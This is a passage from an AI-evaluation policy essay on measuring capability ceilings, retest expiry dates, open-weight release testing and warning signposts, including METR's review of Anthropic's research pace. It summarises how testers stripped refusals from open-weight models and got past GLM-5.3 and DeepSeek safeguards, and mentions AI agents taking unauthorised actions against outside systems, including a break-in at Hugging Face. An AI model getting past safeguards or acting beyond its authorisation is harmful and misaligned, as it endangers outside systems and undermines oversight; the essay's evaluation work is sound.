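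Testers can deal with some of this by running each model at several budgets and plotting the scores. If the curve has flattened, a larger budget of the same kind probably wouldn't help. If it is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. The extra runs take time and money that testers may not have. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster release cycles leave less time to run them. AISI has built a tool that stops a test early where the estimate is already precise and uses the budget where it isn't.

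### Why ability is getting harder to measure

Even with unlimited tokens, testers need tasks that are hard enough. METR popularised the time horizon with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which proposed measuring the length of task that a model completes half the time. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

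Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon of any model (the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time) would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she considered her forecast much too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. If the danger threshold were 16 hours, the test couldn't have shown whether the model had crossed it, because 16 falls within that interval.

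METR published new measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

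Long tasks are difficult to calibrate because someone, preferably several people, has to spend a week on a week-long task to find out how long it takes. Cotra notes that METR has to guess the human time more often for long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how quickly models improve than of exactly how capable any one model is, which is the information needed for a release decision.

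Open-ended work has no answer key. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models still lack judgement that some research requires. But tests graded by people take longer, and the results depend partly on who does the grading.

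### Giving a result an expiry date

A developer that can't measure the ceiling exactly can still estimate how long its test result will remain useful. Let *C* be the ability that the test found and *D* the level at which the model becomes dangerous without further safeguards, both in hours of human work at the same success rate. Suppose that better tools, prompts and scaffolding multiply the ability of the same weights by *g* each month. After *t* months, the model's ability is *C* × *g*ᵗ. Setting this equal to *D* and solving for *t* gives the life of the result:

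months until expiry = ln(*D*/*C*) / ln(*g*)

For illustration, take *C* as 4 hours, *D* as 16 hours and *g* as 1.15, or 15% growth a month. The model's ability must quadruple to reach *D*, which takes ln(4)/ln(1.15), or about ten months. If the test missed half of the model's ability, the model could already do 8 hours of work at launch. Its ability would then only have to double, so the result would expire after about five months.

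The next table shows how much the answer depends on the growth rate. All of these numbers are illustrative too.

| Monthly growth | Test found the full 4 hours | Test missed half, so true ability was 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 months | 14 months |
| 15% | 10 months | 5 months |
| 25% | 6 months | 3 months |

An error in *C* shortens the life of the result by the same proportion in every row. With *g* at 1.15, each factor of two that the test misses shortens it by about five months, and a larger error can eliminate it entirely. Suppose the 4-hour result came from a hacking test with a low token cap, and a bigger token budget would have raised it sevenfold, as in AISI's measurements. The true figure would then be 28 hours, and the result would have expired before the developer published it.

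The formula assumes steady growth, but a single new program may add a lot of ability overnight. Assessors should therefore treat the expiry date as the latest time to retest, and retest sooner if a much better tool appears. Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need, so the formula is less misleading for horizons of several hours.

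The hardest number to find is *g*. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to growth of about 21% a month, and AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months for hacking is equivalent to about 16%. But both estimates compare successive models, so they include the effects of new training. A fixed model should usually improve more slowly, so 15% looks pessimistic for *g*.

A better way to estimate *g* is to test an old model again with the newest tools. If the same weights managed 4-hour tasks in January and 6-hour tasks in July, ability grew by half in six months, or about 7% a month. Testers need to use a generous token budget both times, or they may count ability they missed in January as growth. They should also repeat this for several models and kinds of task, because the rate from one lucky combination of model and tool might not apply to anything else.

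### Safety margins

A developer can also use the formula in reverse, to choose how long a result should last and calculate how low the score must be. For a result to last six months, assuming 15% monthly growth and a test that may have missed half the model's ability, the model would have to score below 16 / (2 × 1.15⁶), or about 3.5 hours. The gap between 3.5 hours and the 16-hour danger threshold is the safety margin.

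Davidson and colleagues proposed such a buffer in 2023, with protections starting at ability levels below those considered dangerous. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) also recommends conservative margins because evaluations may miss abilities that unknown prompts or scaffolding could bring out.

Critics can fairly object that such margins rest on guesses. If growth is really 5% a month, a model scoring 6 hours would stay acceptable for the same six months, so a developer that assumed 15% would needlessly hold back a model that scored 5 hours. Better data may not settle the growth rate soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. If the pace of new models at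 a single company is this uncertain, the effect of tools that don't exist yet is probably even harder to predict.

Tests can also overstate what a model does in practice, which would make a margin based on them too wide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on real work inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons that Naam infers from the models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model that can rebuild a well-specified program may struggle with messy real projects where nobody has specified the goal.

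This is a good argument against using a single time horizon for every danger. It is weaker for hacking, where, as in the benchmarks, the goal is often clear and the attacker can check each step. An assessor might therefore use a wide margin for breaking into computers and a narrower one for work that depends on judgement, if tests with larger budgets and better tools support this in each field. HealthBench's flat curve is a reason to expect little gain from more tokens on medical questions, but it is almost no evidence about whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen.

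A margin also doesn't have to block a release. A developer could launch the 5-hour model with stricter filters and closer monitoring, set an early expiry date, and test it again with the tools available by then. If the score has barely moved, the developer can lower its estimate of *g* and relax the restrictions. Overestimating *g* would then mean some extra testing and inconvenience for some customers. Underestimating it is worse, because attackers may find the new ability before the developer does. This approach works only while the developer can still restrict the model, which it can't do once anyone has downloaded the weights.

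## Open-weight release, where a single gate fits best

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, control access, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. A company that tested a closed model badly can still restrict it after release, but with open weights, only testing before publication can keep the model out of attackers' hands.

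Publishing weights is also the closest thing in AI to the discrete event that a release gate is designed for. It happens on a public date and involves one fixed file that a hash identifies exactly.

### The four premises for a published file

The premise that the tested version is the same as the released version is easiest to satisfy with open weights. Testers can record the hash of the file they examined, and anyone who downloads the model can check that their copy matches. But if the company also offers the model in its own app with added filters, tests of the app are poor evidence of how the model behaves without them.

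The stability premise holds for the released file but not for modified versions of it. Users train the model further, compress it, merge it with other models and upload the results under new names. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research on merging in which one bad model can spoil the combined result. A re-test rule can do little about these modifications, because the developer often doesn't know who is modifying the model and can't stop them.

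The ceiling premise fails for the same reason. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that both models use the same base model and that every gain came from post-training. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the new model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Z.ai has more expertise and data than most attackers, but a tester who examined GLM-5.2 in June would still have had to allow for a gain of that size on the same base model.

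The before-release premise is no more reliable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer's staff and testers still use the model before publication and could cause an accident. Theft matters less if the developer was going to publish the weights anyway, but a thief who took them before the test could have a model that the developer would have withheld.

### Testing what an attacker could make of it

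An ordinary test of the published weights partly measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, but attackers can remove those refusals. Testers therefore have to assume how much money, skill and data an attacker has, and try to make the model as harmful as possible within those limits. They then compare the result with a danger threshold and with what attackers can already get elsewhere.

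OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods, which are probably better than most attackers' methods. They removed nearly all the model's refusals without reducing its general ability, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third field in which OpenAI tracks severe risks, because the model was not close to being dangerous in that field.

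In biology, the modifications made a large difference on some tests. The ordinary model scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the modified model beat the human expert baseline. The modified model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified gpt-oss scored one point better than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and worse on the other three. On further tests with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, with a web browser.

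The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. No model in the comparison could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. Most of the failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Somebody searching a private copy of a program for flaws might manage that many, but the defenders of a live system would probably notice.

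The study could still have underestimated what an attacker can do. Its training sets were fairly small and its scaffolding was simple, and Wallace and colleagues did not try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also tested a near-final checkpoint, so their results don't exactly apply to the weights OpenAI released.

A fixed budget also buys more over time. Suppose better methods cut the cost of a given amount of improvement to a third each year. An attack that costs $1 million at publication would then cost about $110,000 two years later, and many more people could afford it. The developer of a closed model can set an expiry date on its test result and test again. The developer of an open-weight model has to allow for cheaper attacks and better tools when deciding whether to release the weights.

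### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI showed an early draft of the study to outside reviewers, including METR (2025), which made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine of them. METR wanted more checks on the laboratory protocol test, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version after an earlier one had overestimated their performance. That test mattered a great deal because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline.

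OpenAI deliberately kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference to the earlier draft from its published account.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published what would count as reaching the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore judge how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, but not how close the model came to the High level.

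METR also described a case that the study did not cover. A biology start-up could do major retraining for legitimate purposes and publish the result, and an attacker with few resources could start from that improved version. The attacker's own budget would then no longer be the right limit on how much retraining to assume, because the start-up would have already paid for the expensive part.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after the modifications. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

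### Can developers make weights that resist modification?

Safety training offers little protection once an attacker has the weights, as the gpt-oss study showed. A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with text on dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. Models trained without that text kept their general abilities but did poorly on questions related to biological threats. They also resisted adversarial fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens, the best result of any method at the time. Filtering also worked well alongside circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful output.

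However, an attack using 300 million tokens is small. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 7 billion parameters on that many tokens would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One modern AI chip can do that in less than a day. The million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's study could afford tens of thousands of times as much computation, and the experiment doesn't show whether filtering would withstand an attack of that size.

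OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but whose biology data had not been cut this way. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it, but it suggests that filtering has to be thorough to work.

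Even after thorough filtering, an attacker can supply the missing knowledge by training the model on it, given enough data and computing power, or by connecting the model to a browser. In the gpt-oss study, browsing and the removal of refusals accounted for most of the improvement in biology. Filtering also seems less suited to hacking, which depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, so filtering out what hackers need would make the model a worse programmer.

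The safeguards on GLM-5.3 show how far practice still was from tamper resistance in 2026. Z.ai did use a release gate, holding back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. According to Baptista and Chen, the protections included systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. But only the refusal training is part of the weights, so people who run the model themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring.

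Those refusals were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in this comparison, but government testers have had similar results with other open-weight models.

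### What governments found in Chinese models

CAISI and AISI have tested several of these models, with varying timing. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, after its weights were public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 8 July, three weeks after the model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

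The two institutes were faster with Moonshot's next major model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model as a service and four days before the weights were due. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of building working attacks from known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

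In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so this shows only that the model can attack small, badly defended networks once it has initial access. But every model in OpenAI's August 2025 study had failed at simulated network attacks without hints. Although the tests were different, the reassuring hacking results for gpt-oss are weak evidence about open-weight models released a year later.

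Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent any of this work. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. AISI didn't use special elicitation to improve the models' performance, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate what they can do. An attacker who modified the weights might do better. These tests are therefore useful for comparing published models, but they don't estimate a worst case, which OpenAI tried to do in its study.

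The Kimi K3 assessment could not stop the release either. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover open-source models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### How much warning a closed model gives

Dangerous abilities have usually appeared in closed models first. Testing a closed model can therefore show which abilities may soon appear in models that anyone can download, and defenders can use the time before then to prepare.

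Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap as the time from the first day a public closed model scored as well as the open-weight model on a general index to the day the open-weight model's weights came out. Epoch AI uses its own index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies Epoch AI's method to hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap from the length of tasks that models can complete. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's estimate of the gap for DeepSeek V4.

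| Source | Open-weight model | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release; 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Leading models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
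| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable planning range. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released through most of 2025, so defenders now have less time to prepare. For general ability, the most recent Chinese leader took only about two months to catch up. An organisation that needs its defences ready before the weights appear should plan for the short end of the range, because planning for the average gap would make it late about half the time.

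Earlier testing of closed models would give more warning. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Z.ai's two-week delay put the release of GLM-5.3's weights at around 28 August. Defenders who learned of the danger from the announcement had a little under five months, but a public warning when internal use began would have given them six. Anthropic's partners used the time they had to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software with Mythos Preview, though finding a flaw is only the first step toward fixing it everywhere.

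The gap between closed and open-weight models may not persist. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. An open-weight developer could also be the first to reach some dangerous ability, in which case there would be no earlier closed model to serve as a warning.

### Is marginal risk the right standard?

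OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would be dangerous in absolute terms and how much it would add to what attackers could already do, which is its marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after releasing the model.

The argument for this standard is that blocking a release prevents little harm if attackers can download an equally good model, and it denies the model to everyone else. AISI lists benefits of open weights, including private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks and safety research that needs the weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted by The Next Web, calls that overstated because a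 ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

There is also little public evidence so far of the harm that critics fear. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance. Yet the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about the longer term. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and the weights will remain available for years.

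The main problem with marginal risk is that small increases add up, as they also do when a developer compares each update only with the one before. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and the danger threshold is 50. Four companies in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the last. Each can truthfully report that it added little, but the best open-weight model now scores 52. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this problem and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

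Test scores can also understate what a release adds because they leave out cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still add risk if it makes attacks 45 times cheaper. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, because they modified it but not the rival open-weight models.

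Developers can avoid accepting a large increase in risk through a series of small ones by first setting an absolute limit, then using marginal risk only for models that stay below that limit in a worst-case test. They should measure marginal risk against what attackers could get at a fixed earlier date, so that one release can't be used to justify the next.

The hard case is a model that exceeds the limit when an equally dangerous one is already public. Holding it back would protect fewer people than the limit was meant to, so the argument that release adds little risk is strongest here. But the developer should have to show that the existing model is as capable, as cheap and as easy to misuse once somebody has modified both. If the comparison is uncertain, it makes sense to wait, because the developer can't take the weights back after publishing them.

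## Choosing signposts that show risk escaping the gate

The developer of a closed model can still add security, restrict access or run new tests after one of the four premises fails, but only if somebody notices the failure. Signposts, the warning signs chosen in advance in Dewar's planning method, help people notice it. Without them, people tend to learn of a failure from the accident it causes, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

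### What makes a signpost usable

Each signpost should track a single premise, so that people know what to fix when the signpost changes. An overall index of AI progress is too general. It could rise because a company's internal models are getting further ahead of its public ones, which calls for earlier testing, or because new tools are making old models more capable, which calls for retesting.

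Someone outside the developer should also be able to observe the signpost. Anyone can see when a model launches, and an auditor with an ordinary account can send it the same prompts every month. But only evaluators the company lets in can see benchmark scores for unreleased models. A measure kept inside the company may help its managers, but a regulator can't use it to check whether they are wrong.

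People should set the threshold and the response before they see any readings. Once a measure has risen, a company with a launch planned for next month has a reason to look for flaws in the measure, and it will usually find some. The response can be modest, such as commissioning an outside review within 30 days.

A warning also has to leave enough time for the response. If an outside review takes three months and better security takes another three, a signpost for a danger that requires both must cross its threshold at least six months before the danger arrives. That usually means setting the threshold well below the level anyone considers dangerous.

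### Eight signposts and their readings

The four signposts in the next table concern the before-release premise. The thresholds are starting points for a developer and its overseers to debate, since nobody has tried them as a set.

| Signpost | Data source | Observer | Suggested threshold and response | Likely false alarm | Reading, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days from first internal use to launch | System cards; staff statements | Anyone, after launch; a regulator earlier, if the company reports the start date | 30 days: publish a risk report on the internal model | Counting a small trial as general use | 42 for Mythos Preview (to partner access); at least 24 for GPT-6 Astra |
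| Models used internally and never released | Company announcements; leaks; outside reviews | Evaluators with access; others see only what emerges | Any such model that outperforms the best public one: assess it as if for launch | A model that is only waiting for its launch date | Crossed at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to insiders |
| Incidents in training or evaluation | Incident reports; security logs | Regulators; the outsiders affected | One unauthorised action against an outside system: pause similar runs and investigate | Better detection or wider reporting duties | Crossed in 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI |
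| Pace of AI research inside the company | Benchmark scores and training data for internal models | Evaluators with access | 1.5 times the earlier rate: outside review. Twice the rate: tighter limits on internal use | A slow baseline period; a single large jump | About 2 at Anthropic, with 1.3 to 3 plausible |

The first row needs a standard start date. METR recently used a workable one, the day a model became available to most of the company's employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Models that never launch also have such a date, so outsiders can place them on the same timeline as public ones. A regulator who knows the date can start counting without waiting for the launch.

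The other four signposts concern what happens at or after release.

| Signpost | Data source | Observer | Suggested threshold and response | Likely false alarm | Reading, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between tested and served versions (same-version premise) | Hashes; replies saved during the safety test | Auditors with those replies; evaluators with server access | One mismatch that a repeat confirms: explain it within a week or test the served version | Different settings or server hardware | No public reading for leading closed models; 11 of 31 Llama endpoints in 2024 |
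| Unexplained behaviour change on fixed prompts (stability premise) | The same prompts, sent regularly | Anyone with an account | A 3-point fall in refusals of harmful requests that a repeat confirms and no change log explains: partial retest | Chance; a server fault | No public series on refusals; one 23-day study found 8 lasting changes of some kind at 53 endpoints |
| Capability growth on fixed weights (ceiling premise) | Old models, retested with new tools | Outside testers | Growth of half in six months: bring the expiry date forward | Too small a token budget in the earlier test | No regular public series |
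| Cumulative change since the last full test (stability premise) | The developer's scores and version records | Evaluators with access | A 5-point rise in any dangerous-ability score, or six months: full test | Test questions that leaked into the training data | No public figure for any leading developer |

The empty readings in this table are partly due to neglect. An outside tester could begin the checks on refusals without anyone's permission, using an ordinary account and about 1,400 prompts per round. By contrast, several signposts for the period before release have crossed their thresholds, but outsiders know this mostly from what companies chose to disclose.

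### METR's measurement of research pace at Anthropic

The pace of research matters for the before-release premise because faster progress leaves less time to examine each internal model and can put those models further ahead of anything the public has seen. This signpost has had the most thorough assessment of the eight, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

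METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, working the combined hours of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on records and on what employees said.

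The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's chart puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

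The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this gap could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

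Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They based this partly on evidence METR could not publish. The estimate applies to tasks with checkable results, and performance on these overstates how useful a model is in practice. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

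METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that this might change. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

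Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the details could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

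METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR depends on donations and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's judgement is more credible because it published the conflict and criticised the redactions, but the public still has to take the most important parts on trust.

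### Why faster employees are a different measure

Companies more often publish figures about their staff. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers more than doubled their output, if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagreed. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence.

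These figures can all be much higher than the pace of model improvement. Cotra (2026), who took no part in METR's assessment, calculates how large the gap might be in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so their growth rates add up. Suppose both normally contribute 1 unit of growth a year, for a total of 2. To double the total to 4 without faster growth in compute, software has to contribute 3 units, three times its usual amount. If software normally contributes twice as much as compute, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast as usual to double the total.

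Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If software progress depends equally on labour and compute for experiments, it is proportional to √(labour × compute). Tripling progress with the same compute then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speedup comes from AI, Cotra gets 4 to 9 times the labour, and suggests that perhaps 10 times is necessary now, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

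That is close to the staff's 12 times, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because Cotra's estimate would change a lot under different assumptions. The calculation is more useful as a reason not to use employees' speed as the signpost, since a company could truthfully report a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity while its models improved less than twice as fast as before.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

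The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, writing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, proposes that Anthropic simply caught up with OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and AI coding assistants were not yet good enough to have caused the 2024 change.

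Epoch AI's findings give nostalgebraist's theory some indirect support. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around when reasoning models arrived, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. It suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's faster pace should now stay roughly constant, so a second acceleration in 2027 would be evidence against the theory.

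Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of the acceleration to computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling it takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly had more ideas to test would buy more compute to test them, and that in that case AI's own share of the acceleration is less than half.

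This argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do, and the public data don't show whether it did. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still the original cause. But Tadepalli thinks the distinction favours rules that restrict compute for research.

The acceleration could also be partly a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have used unusually large amounts of compute on it, in which case progress could slow again. Dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits METR's chart well. METR rejected a jump alone as the explanation, partly because newer unreleased models continued the faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal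 models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who tracked only released models could have mistaken a lasting change for a temporary one.

The pace is still faster under all of these explanations. They mainly raise doubts about how much of the increase comes from AI and whether it will continue, so METR's estimate of the pace is more reliable than its 80% figure.

### OpenAI's loss curve

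In November 2026, OpenAI made public a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss is 0.51. Researchers also call it log-perplexity.

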